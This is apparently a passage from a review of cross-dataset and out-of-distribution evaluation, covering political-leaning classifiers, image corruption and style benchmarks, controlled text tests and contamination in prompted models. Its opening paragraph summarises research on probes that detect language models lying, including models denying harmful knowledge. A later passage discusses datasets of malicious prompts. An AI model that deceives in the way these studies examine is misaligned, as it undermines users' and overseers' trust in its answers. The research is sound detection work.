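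A score far below chance may be a sign of shared information. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) asked a language model whether its last answer had been deceptive, filled in "No" as its reply, and trained a probe on the resulting activations. On a dataset where models deny knowing something harmful, the transferred probe had an AUC of 0.12 in a deeper layer, while a new probe trained on half the dataset had 0.95. Reversing the transferred probe's scores would give 0.88, so it could already separate the lies from the honest answers fairly well, but researchers would need some labels from the target dataset to know that the scores needed reversing.

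### Political leaning

The gap can remain large even with many training sources. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) identifies 12 datasets that label American texts as left, right or, in some cases, centre. It uses ten of them in a LODO test, with up to 2,000 training examples from each. The table gives average F1 scores for three of the models. POLITICS is a version of RoBERTa with further pretraining on political news.

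| Model | Datasets used in training | Left-out dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.9 | 49.4 |
| RoBERTa | 79.7 | 52.1 |
| POLITICS | 83.2 | 60.8 |

Volf and Simko also trained models on one dataset at a time. Across the same ten training sets, BERT averaged about 43 on the other datasets and POLITICS about 54. Training on nine datasets instead of one therefore used far more data but added only about seven points, leaving most of the gap. The comparison is rough because some datasets have no centre class.

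With 10,000 examples per dataset and better settings, POLITICS scored 64.1 on left-out data and DeBERTa-large scored 66.2. Even these scores are optimistic, because Volf and Simko saved several versions of each model during training and chose the one that did best on other examples from the left-out dataset.

This choice also makes the gap look smaller for DeBERTa-large, which scored only 75.4 on the datasets it was trained on. When Volf and Simko trained it on all ten datasets and chose the version that did best across them, it averaged 87.2. Measured against that score, the loss from leaving a dataset out is 21 points instead of 9. The corresponding loss for POLITICS is 19.5 points.

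The effect of holding out a dataset varies widely. On Qbias, a set of short news texts, the POLITICS model scored 42.9 when Qbias was left out of training and only 51.0 when it was included, so the dataset is hard either way. On a set of short political statements written by GPT-4, the scores were 45.9 and 84.2, so most of the difficulty disappeared when the training data included similar statements.

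### Datasets with a common origin

A leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test treats each dataset as a separate domain, but datasets often share texts, annotators or methods. If the training data includes a dataset closely related to the held-out one, the test may be hardly stricter than a random split.

Shared texts are the easiest problem to find. Volf and Simko compared titles where they could, and otherwise searched the other datasets for about 50 characters from the middle of each text. Two datasets from the same research group shared 5,132 texts, 80.2% of one and 66.5% of the other. Both also overlapped with a third dataset, so Volf and Simko excluded both from the LODO test.

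Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact duplicates in other datasets. Fomin writes that LODO eliminates the resulting leakage, but it eliminates only leakage from duplicates within a dataset. If the same prompt occurs in two datasets, holding one out leaves the other copy in training. Fomin also expects the gap to widen after duplicates are removed, which is more plausible.

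Datasets can be closely related without sharing any texts. Five of the ten political datasets take their labels from AllSides, an organisation that rates the leaning of news outlets, and three of these give every article the rating of its outlet. A model could learn to recognise an outlet's style in one dataset and use it to label other articles from that outlet in the left-out dataset. It would then score well on the LODO test for the same reason that classifiers score well on ISOT. Volf and Simko acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

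Shared templates cause a similar problem. Fomin merged two datasets of malicious prompts because every example in both began with the same instructions. Had the datasets stayed separate, a probe could have identified the held-out one from those instructions alone.

A stricter test leaves out a whole family of related datasets. Fomin did this for four broad categories of prompt. For the two datasets of direct harmful requests, accuracy was 71.1% when one was left out at a time and 44.6% when both were. For the other categories, leaving out the whole family lowered accuracy by a further 0.7 to 3.7 points. Leaving out the whole family is the better test if a company is worried about a new type of attack, but it can keep related datasets in training if it expects new examples of familiar attacks.

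Even datasets with separate origins can share shortcuts. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) tested question-answering models for seven shortcuts and found that some datasets exposed them much better than others. TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, exposed them best, but a model trained on it relied on shortcuts almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD or Natural Questions. In the MRQA competition, a team from Apple also found that models trained on TriviaQA did poorly on other datasets, and that using fewer TriviaQA examples improved the overall result. Adding a source to the training data can therefore make a model less robust, even when that source would have been a good test set.

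## How image benchmarks vary style and corruption, and why text differs

Holding out a whole dataset changes many things at once, so a researcher who sees performance drop must then work out which change caused it. Researchers in computer vision often change one property of labelled pictures instead, such as sharpness, or collect drawings and paintings of objects that a network learned to recognise from photographs. Yu and colleagues describe image test sets that vary the style, background, location or amount of corruption, whereas the shifts in GLUE-X and BOSS come from combining text collected from different sources.

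### Corruption in measured doses

The best-known corruption benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It uses test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A program damages each picture in 15 ways:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which resemble the speckles of a photo taken in poor light or damaged in transmission.
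- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. Each version keeps the original image's label, so nobody has to relabel it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions and to say so if they do. They also supply four extra corruptions, one from each group, for tuning a network before the test. Few cross-source text tests provide similar data for tuning, which is one reason researchers so often tune on the target data.

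A network's score on one corruption is its corruption error. Let E(s, c) be the share of pictures it gets wrong at severity s of corruption c, and let A(s, c) be the same figure for AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick. Then:

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ A(s, c)

where both sums run over the five severities. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps a destructive corruption such as fog from counting for more than a mild one such as brightness. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

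A network can get a low mCE just by being accurate on clean pictures. The relative version therefore subtracts each network's clean error, E₀ or A₀, at every severity:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E₀] / Σ [A(s, c) − A₀]

Suppose the two networks have these error rates, in percent, on clean and foggy pictures:

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network | 24 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
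| AlexNet | 44 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |

The corruption error is 250/350, or 71%, because the new network makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet does. The relative error is (250 − 5 × 24) / (350 − 5 × 44) = 130/130, or 100%, because fog increases both networks' error rates by the same amount.

The real results followed much the same pattern. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, nearly halved AlexNet's clean error but had a slightly worse relative score than AlexNet. The other networks in the table are later designs.

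| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness to corruption barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. That is probably a little harsh, because at high severities their measure is biased against networks that start with a low error rate. Relative error is a network's source drop divided by AlexNet's, and a network that starts with a lower error rate can lose more points before it reaches 100% error. In the invented example, AlexNet can lose at most 56 points and the new network 76, so a corruption that made every picture unrecognisable would give the new network a relative error of 136%.

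The labels are also open to doubt at the highest severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range as "from negligible to pulverizing". A picture of a frog is still labeled "frog" after noise is added, but with enough noise nobody could be expected to see the frog.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how stable a network's predictions are, which doesn't require labels. It gives the network a sequence of more than 30 frames, each barely different from the one before, and counts how often the top prediction changes. Each change means at least one of the two predictions was wrong. When a picture gradually changed in size, ResNet-18's top prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

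### The same objects in other styles

Style benchmarks test larger shifts. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, which stands for photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It has 9,991 images in seven classes, such as dog, guitar and house, collected from three existing datasets and Google Images.

Li and colleagues thought that existing benchmarks were too easy and had little practical use. VLCS, for example, combines four collections of photographs, and more photographs are usually easy to get. Sketches and paintings in a particular style are scarce, so there is a reason to train a model on photographs and hope that it also works on these images.

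Training on all but one domain and testing on the one left out lowered accuracy by an average of 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS, so changing the style lowered accuracy about twice as much as changing the photo collection.

Accuracy differs widely between styles, which the averages don't show. With plain training on the other three PACS domains, AlexNet scored 87.7% on photographs and 54.1% on sketches. But photographs were not really new to the network, because it had been pretrained on ImageNet. *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives the same explanation for its own baseline's high photo scores.

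DomainNet is much larger, with 345 classes and 569,010 pictures in six styles: photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick drawings. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, took the quick drawings directly from an online game and collected the other five styles by typing phrases such as "aeroplane painting" into search engines. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing unsuitable pictures from the search results. Two people checked each one and kept it only if both agreed, which left 423,500 of the original 1.2 million.

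ImageNet-R is a test set for networks trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) sought out what those instructions excluded and collected 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Crowdworkers filtered the images, and graduate students then checked them. ResNet-50's error rate was 7.9% on ordinary photographs of these classes and 63.9% on the renditions.

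In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created Stylized-ImageNet by running every ImageNet picture through a style-transfer program, which kept the broad shapes and replaced the surface detail with that of a randomly chosen painting. They trained one ResNet-50 on the original images and another on the stylized ones, then tested each on both sets. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five predictions.

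| Trained on | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.9 | 16.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 82.6 | 79.0 |

From photographs to stylised pictures, the source drop is 76.5 points and the target drop is 62.6. Only the 13.9-point difference comes from the stylised pictures being harder. A network trained on stylised pictures scores 79.0% on them, which is good evidence that most labels are still correct after the change of style. From stylised pictures to photographs, the score rises by 3.6 points but is still 10.3 points below that of a network trained on photographs. Calderon and colleagues would call this an Unobserved case.

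Geirhos and colleagues explain the collapse by the networks' reliance on texture. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. Relying on texture works on photographs, so ordinary ImageNet scores don't reveal it. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, still scored 70.0% on ImageNet but 10.0% on the stylised version.

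The cat with elephant skin somewhat exaggerates the preference for texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) notes that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it and is often distorted. Fading the background to white reduced ResNet-50's preference for texture proportionally. Geirhos and colleagues also note that many of these pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise. But this criticism concerns the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and it does little to explain a drop of 62.6 points on Stylized-ImageNet.

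### How a text test compares

The table sets these benchmarks beside the usual cross-source test, in which someone pairs two text datasets from different makers.

| | ImageNet-C | Image styles | Two text datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the labelling rule stay the same? | Yes | Mostly, and people often checked | Unknown without relabelling |
| Does the change have a dose? | Five levels | Only if software makes the change | No |
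| Does one factor change at a time? | Yes | Style, plus whatever comes with it | Almost never |
| Are the classes the same? | Always | Yes, by selection | Often only after merging or dropping some |
| Does it resemble real use? | For cameras, partly | For some uses | Often, if someone chose the pair with a use in mind |

The most important difference between image and text benchmarks is in the labels. Two teams can easily disagree about whether an insult is hate speech, but they would agree without guidelines that a painted giraffe is a giraffe. Yu and colleagues cite a finding that covariate shift dominates in image and text data, while concept shift is common in tabular data. Covariate shift may dominate in restaurant reviews, but this seems unlikely for the hate speech datasets.

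Image classes don't always match either. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on one set of video frames less well than on other new test sets (an R² of 0.83, compared with at least 0.95 for the others). They attributed this partly to a mismatch between the video classes and ImageNet's. PACS avoids the problem by keeping only seven classes that all its sources share, which is easy to do for objects such as dogs and guitars.

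Only ImageNet-C holds everything else fixed. A search for "aeroplane painting" returns different aeroplanes from those in the photographs, perhaps older ones, seen from other angles and against other skies. The proportions also change, since DomainNet has about 510 photographs per class but only about 150 pieces of clip art. So the other benchmarks have some of the faults of a cross-source test, although the intended change probably outweighs the unintended ones.

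Vision researchers can also vary one recorded attribute of natural pictures. *The Many Faces of Robustness* includes Google StreetView pictures of shop fronts, which models classify by type of business. The training pictures show North American shops in 2019, taken with a new camera. Each test set changes only one of the year, the camera and the country. Error rates roughly doubled for shops in France, while the year and the camera made little difference. This is like splitting Yelp reviews by cuisine, and it has the same limit, because changing the country to France changes both the architecture and the design of the shops.

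The main strength of cross-source text tests is realism. A company that trains a classifier on product reviews may well run it on tweets, with all the differences between the two present at once. Few people will ever need to classify photographs repainted in the style of a random artist. Blur and fog do occur in real photographs, however, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* found that results on artificial blur were correlated with results on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Text tests are not always realistic either, since a pair of datasets chosen for their popularity may not resemble any real use.

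### Why text resists the same recipe

Blurring a photograph of a dog changes nearly every pixel, but the correct label is still "dog". In text, deleting "not" from "I would not buy this again" turns a complaint into praise, while replacing the whole sentence with "ordering it was a mistake" changes every word and keeps the label the same. The share of words changed is therefore a poor measure of how severe a change to text is, and there is no obvious better one.

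Pixels can also be changed by tiny amounts, but changing text means swapping whole words or characters, and no word is one tenth of the way from "good" to "bad". FreeLB makes small changes to the word vectors inside a model, but a person couldn't read and label the resulting vectors.

Style is harder to separate from content in text than in pictures. A painting and a photograph can show the same dog, but rewriting a film review as a tweet removes content. IMDb reviews are more than ten times as long as the tweets in SemEval, so the rewrite would cut nine tenths of what the reviewer said. If a lukewarm review praises the acting and complains about the plot, the tweet's label depends on which part is kept. Style can also carry meaning. "This game is sick" is praise from a teenager, but a program that rewrote it in formal English might easily produce "this game is ill" or "this game is disgusting".

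In collected text, style varies along with topic and author. The people who post on Twitter about airlines are mostly not the people who write long film reviews, and their complaints are about different things. The only way to find out what the same person would have written about the same flight in another style is to ask them to write it.

### Controlled changes to text

Some changes to text are still safe enough to make by rule. Misspellings are the closest equivalent to image noise, because a program can swap neighbouring letters in a chosen share of the words, and that share roughly sets how severe the corruption is. A reader can usually recover the original, but one wrong letter can turn "now" into "not". That is why Yuan and colleagues had people check the altered comments in AdvCivil, a precaution that ImageNet-C doesn't need.

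Dialect is another property that a program can change. *Multi-VALUE* (2023), by Ziems and colleagues, rewrites standard English using rules for 189 grammatical features found in 50 varieties of English. One common feature is leaving out a form of "be", so that "she is working" becomes "she working". The facts stay the same, so the answer to a question about the sentence should too. This comes closer to changing style alone than any pair of existing datasets does. But real speakers also differ in what they talk about and when they use each feature, and a program that applies grammatical rules doesn't reproduce those differences.

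Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) went further in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models on one skill at a time. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses short, simple examples with known labels, such as sentences containing a negation.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing Chicago with Dallas in a tweet about a flight, and checks that the prediction stays put.
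- A directional test makes a change whose effect is known. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint, for example, shouldn't make the predicted sentiment more positive.

The invariance test works much like ImageNet-P, since it needs no label for the original text. The directional test has no counterpart in ImageNet-C. Changing a single word can reverse a text's label, which makes random edits risky but also lets a researcher reverse the label on purpose and check whether the model's prediction changes to match. It would be much harder to turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog with an equally small and reliable edit.

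These tests don't estimate performance on new text. If a model fails 30% of the negation tests, its accuracy on next month's reviews depends on how often reviewers use negation and how closely their sentences resemble the templates. A cross-source test measures accuracy on new text directly, at least for the target dataset, but doesn't explain it.

### When vision researchers change datasets

Computer vision also has a tradition of cross-source testing. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested whether a classifier could identify which of 12 popular datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, even though the datasets were all supposed to represent the visual world in general.

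This is partly because each team had its own habits in choosing pictures. Cars in one collection mostly appeared from the side, while another had many racing cars. Torralba and Efros then trained detectors for cars and people on one collection and tested them on the others, where the detectors generally did worse. Text datasets have the same problem, but their differences come from writers and websites rather than photographers and search terms.

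Dataset bias persists in larger collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment of identifying which dataset a picture came from, using modern networks and three very large collections of web images. A network chose the correct collection for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33% for guessing. People who tried the task averaged only about 45%, so the network relied mostly on cues that are not obvious to the eye.

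These scores don't measure how much accuracy a classifier would lose when moved from one collection to another. Arora and colleagues' two kinds of film review were also easy to tell apart, but the loss in accuracy between them was small. The game is more useful as a warning, before any training, that two datasets differ in ways their makers never intended.

To build ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure for collecting ImageNet's test pictures as closely as they could, as others later did when they rebuilt SQuAD from new text. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of networks, although people do about equally well on both sets. According to *The Many Faces of Robustness*, later researchers found a statistical bias in how the new pictures had been selected, and correcting for it reduced the drop to an estimated 3.6 points. A small difference in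 selection can therefore produce most of the measured drop, even when a team tries to change nothing. Selection could differ much more between two text datasets that nobody tried to match.

### Does robustness to corruption carry over?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 test conditions to see whether networks that are robust to artificial corruption are also robust to new photographs. ImageNet-C would be far more valuable if they were. The study calls a shift synthetic if someone modified the pictures to create it, and natural if the pictures are unmodified. Effective robustness to corruptions correlated weakly (0.24, as mentioned earlier) with effective robustness on the photographs in ImageNetV2.

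That figure is an average over many corruptions. Performance under some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, correlated more closely with performance on new datasets. But networks trained on brightened or blurred pictures showed no substantial gain on those datasets, so the correlation doesn't give researchers a method for improving robustness.

Taori and colleagues found that only training on much larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. One network trained on 300 million images did not benefit. Shrinking ImageNet's training set, or the number of classes in it, lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness, which suggests that the quantity of data alone does not determine it.

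*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputes the general conclusion. Its main evidence is ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R under different kinds of training:

| Training | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 |
| With about ten times as much labelled data | 62.8 |
| With speckle noise | 62.1 |
| With style transfer | 58.5 |
| With two methods that distort pictures in varied ways | 53.2 |

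The renditions are natural pictures by Taori and colleagues' definition. Artificial distortion helped with them far more than extra data did, but it did little for the shop fronts in France.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In an appendix, Taori and colleagues also found a clear benefit on ImageNet-R, where the same combination of distortions gave 11.2 points of effective robustness. Training on distorted pictures makes a network less dependent on texture and fine detail. This helps when the new pictures differ in texture, as embroidery and tattoos do, but not when they show a new style of shop window. Such training had little to fix on ImageNetV2 because it consists of ordinary photographs with ordinary textures.

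One would expect the same in text. Training on misspelled words might help a model with hastily typed tweets, but it probably wouldn't help much with a move from film reviews to contracts. Even the benefit for tweets may be small. Belinkov and Bisk, cited by Taori and colleagues, found that robustness to artificial errors in words carried over only to a limited extent to errors that people really make.

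### Where the image benchmarks stand

Scores on the style benchmarks have risen a good deal since 2017, partly because the networks got better. Plain training on PACS averaged 67.1% with AlexNet. The table gives more recent figures, averaged over the held-out styles, from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026). DeiT-S is a small Transformer for images.

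| Network and training | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain | 83.8 | 41.6 |
| DeiT-S, plain | 86.2 | 47.3 |
| DeiT-S, the paper's method | 90.9 | 48.6 |

The method divides the work among several sub-networks and aligns the features of different domains only where the same sub-network handles both. On DomainNet it added 1.3 points, while switching from ResNet-50 to DeiT-S had added 5.7. It added more on PACS, but the sub-networks reached 89.1% there without alignment, so alignment, the idea in the paper's title, accounts for less than half of the gain.

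Results are similar on a benchmark that combines pictures, sound and text. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks for *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* and found that specialised methods brought only marginal gains over plain training. Style is still a problem for networks of this size. When the task was to recognise actions from picture and sound, plain training on videos of people and animals scored 53.4% on cartoons, while a network trained on cartoons scored 88.5%. The benchmark also has a cross-source test, for sentiment in video clips from three separate datasets. Plain training averaged 65.6% on this test, the best specialised method 66.6%, and training on the target dataset 75.2%.

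Larger models may appear to handle unseen styles when they have in fact seen those styles in training. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with captions using a huge collection of both from the web. It can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, with no further training. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), Son, Zhao and colleagues tested it this way on the six DomainNet styles, and its scores averaged 51.8%. That is above the best result in the table, which came from a network trained on five of the six styles. But the web is full of clip art and sketches, so CLIP had probably seen those styles in training.

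Son and colleagues tried to approximate a CLIP model that had not seen DomainNet pictures. They trained CLIP further until a classifier using its internal features could no longer tell DomainNet pictures from random noise. At the same time, they trained it on ordinary captioned pictures to preserve its general abilities. As a control, they trained another copy on the captioned pictures alone.

| Test pictures | Original CLIP | Control | After unlearning |
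|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |

The large losses on DomainNet are weak evidence that CLIP owed its scores to having seen these styles. Training a model to confuse sketches with noise would presumably make it worse at recognizing sketches, however it had learned to do so. The model also doesn't seem to have forgotten sketching as a style. Compared with the control, its score fell by less than a point on ImageNet-Sketch, a separate set of sketches, and by more than seven points on DomainNet's photographs.

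Son and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who trained CLIP from scratch on web data with drawings and other renditions filtered out. The model did markedly worse on those styles. Because the experiment changed only the training data, it supports the suspicion much more directly.

Another result from Son and colleagues suggests that style may no longer be the best thing to vary. They trained CLIP further on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets, and scored how far each dataset was from ImageNet. Accuracy had almost no correlation with how unusual the images looked (−0.10), a much stronger one with how unusual the class names were (−0.61), and the strongest with a score combining the two (−0.76). For a model that works with open-ended class names, new classes seem to matter more than new styles. PACS and ImageNet-R keep the classes fixed, so they can't be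 used to measure the effect of new classes.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data has become ill-defined for models trained on web-scale images and text. Most developers of these models don't publish the training data, and there is no list of known classes to show which classes are unknown. Their benchmark instead uses about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common objects in unusual forms, or objects that have little to do with the rest of the scene. All ten models they tested did worse on these questions than on ordinary examples.

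Lin and colleagues found the objects using models that score how well a picture matches a description. They treated an object as out-of-distribution when its scores were abnormal, and people then checked the selection. This method is practical when the training data is unknown, but it has the same circularity as choosing BOSS's targets by difficulty. If similar models share weaknesses, objects that one model matches badly will tend to be hard for the next one too, whether or not its training data contained anything like them.

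## Applying the test to models trained on much of the web

A cross-source test trains a model on one source and tests it on others, but a researcher who only prompts a chat model hasn't chosen its training data. Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The model's pretraining may have included millions of reviews with star ratings, and perhaps the test set itself. Its instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, may have included labelled datasets for the same task. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) reports that the later training of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K is therefore hardly an out-of-distribution test for OLMo 2.

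Outsiders can't check whether test data is out-of-distribution (OOD) for most commercial models. *Robustness in Large Language Models* keeps the usual definition of OOD data, which is hard to apply when the training distribution is secret. Even full access to the training data wouldn't settle every case. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) finds no standard definition that separates generalisation from contamination, the presence of test data or close relatives of it in the training data. Pretraining is meant to teach a model what praise looks like from a million reviews, but not to show it the test reviews with their labels. Training on close paraphrases of the test reviews falls somewhere in between.

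### Locating the shift

The GenBench taxonomy, which Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) set out in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, helps make the problem precise. It treats pretraining, training on the task and testing as three stages, each with its own data distribution, and classifies a shift by the stages it occurs between.

| Where the shift is | Example |
|---|---|
| Training and test, with no pretraining | Sekine's grammars, learned from fiction and tested on press reportage |
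| Fine-tuning and test | BERT fine-tuned on one dataset of exam questions and tested on another |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | BERT fine-tuned and tested on the same dataset of exam questions |
| Pretraining and test | A chat model prompted to label exam questions |
| Several of these at once | A comparison of BERT and RoBERTa on new targets after fine-tuning |

Most of the tests described so far involve a shift between fine-tuning data and test data, and the researcher knows both and can compare them. With a prompted model, the only shift is between pretraining data and test data, and the researcher often knows only the test data.

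Hupkes and colleagues call a shift "assumed" when a paper claims to test generalisation without checking how the test data relate to the training data. They reviewed 449 papers with 619 experiments and found that the share of assumed shifts had grown over five years. They consider this a move in the wrong direction and suspect that large, private training corpora are the main cause. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* is a later example. It stated as an assumption that its two benchmarks were out-of-distribution.

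A prompt can also change the kind of shift. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. They call this label shift, but in the terms used here it is concept shift. If the prompt says that the text is a mascara review, the conflict disappears because the input now includes the information that determines the label. In the same way, a prompt can include the target's labelling guidelines, which an ordinary fine-tuned classifier cannot use.

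### Demonstrations as the source

Many prompts contain a few solved examples, called demonstrations, and the model answers the next question without any change to its parameters. This is in-context learning, or few-shot prompting. Calderon and colleagues treat the domain of the demonstrations as the source domain. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise treats the demonstrations as a sample from a source distribution P and the test data as one from a target distribution Q.

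With this convention, researchers can still calculate a source drop and a target drop, but four demonstrations are a much weaker source than 50,000 training examples. Results also depend on how the demonstrations are chosen. In one experiment with no domain shift, *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* used TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data. The model's error was 39.5% with four ordinary demonstrations and 8.1% with four retrieved from a large pool. Researchers who run a cross-source test of a prompted model should therefore report both where the demonstrations came from and how they were selected.

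Yuan and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on BOSS in 2023. The table gives their scores for small fine-tuned models and for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model prompted with demonstrations from the source. Target scores are averages over the three targets of each task. (The fine-tuned toxicity scores differ slightly from those given earlier because the paper contains two sets.)

| Task | Fine-tuned, source | Fine-tuned, targets | Prompted, source | Prompted, targets |
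|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity detection | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Natural language inference | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Named entity recognition | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned models did better on every source, while the prompted model did better on 9 of the 15 targets. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is better for in-distribution data and prompting for out-of-distribution data. But the comparison favours prompting, because BOSS leaves out targets such as IMDb that were easy for a fine-tuned model.

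The 84.6% that text-davinci-003 scored on Amazon when prompted is also less impressive than it looks. T5-3B, a smaller model, scored 84.55% on Amazon and 33.63% on DynaSent when prompted, with or without demonstrations. It was probably answering "positive" nearly every time, which would score about a third on DynaSent because its three classes are balanced. If so, text-davinci-003 was no more accurate on Amazon than a constant answer, and part of its apparent robustness between Amazon and the targets is due to label proportions.

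Yuan and colleagues also tested ten of the targets with demonstrations from the target's own training data, which allows a target drop to be calculated. Using these instead of demonstrations from the source raised the average score of GPT-3.5 Turbo by 1.1 points and lowered that of text-davinci-003 by 1.0. Only question answering benefited consistently. On NewsQA, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 50.4 to 56.6, perhaps because the demonstrations showed how long an answer should be. In the other tasks, where the demonstrations came from made little difference, so they are unlikely to have had the same role as training data in fine-tuning.

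Calderon and colleagues also found small drops. They gave each model four demonstrations and used three domains and 600 examples per task. The table compares GPT-4 with their best fine-tuned model for each task.

| Task | GPT-4, in-domain | GPT-4, cross-domain | Fine-tuned, in-domain | Fine-tuned, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.2 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 91.7 |
| Natural language inference | 87.0 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
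| Aspect-based sentiment | 51.0 | 47.9 | 74.4 | 47.2 |
| Question answering | 71.0 | 71.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
| Summarisation | 64.1 | 64.0 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
| Writing questions | 76.0 | 75.8 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Writing titles | 58.0 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 63.2 |

In aspect-based sentiment analysis, GPT-4 lost 3 points between domains and the fine-tuned model lost 27, but they scored almost the same on the new domain. The fine-tuned model had learned a lot that applied only to its source domain, which GPT-4 had not. GPT-4 is more robust when robustness is measured by the drop in score, but that would be a poor reason to prefer it here.

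The source drop is especially misleading for prompted models. GPT-4's worst source drop in aspect-based sentiment analysis was 28.9 points, but its worst target drop was 6.9. Across the few-shot models, differences in difficulty between domains accounted for 99% of the variation in the source drop on this task and at least 71% on every other task.

### Newer results

These scores are dated, since newer models replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 long ago. More recent papers have reused some of the same datasets with different set-ups. One of these datasets is ANLI, a set of inference problems written to fool models. Yuan and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 36.2% on it, and text-davinci-003 scored 50.9%. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2 32B on only 128 examples from MNLI, the source Yuan and colleagues also used, and it scored 68.3% on ANLI. Guessing gives 50% in their two-class test and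 about 33% in the earlier one. As a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the results are roughly 37% for OLMo2, 26% for text-davinci-003 and 4% for the small fine-tuned model. A model fine-tuned on MNLI therefore doesn't have to fail on ANLI, at least if the pretrained model is larger and newer.

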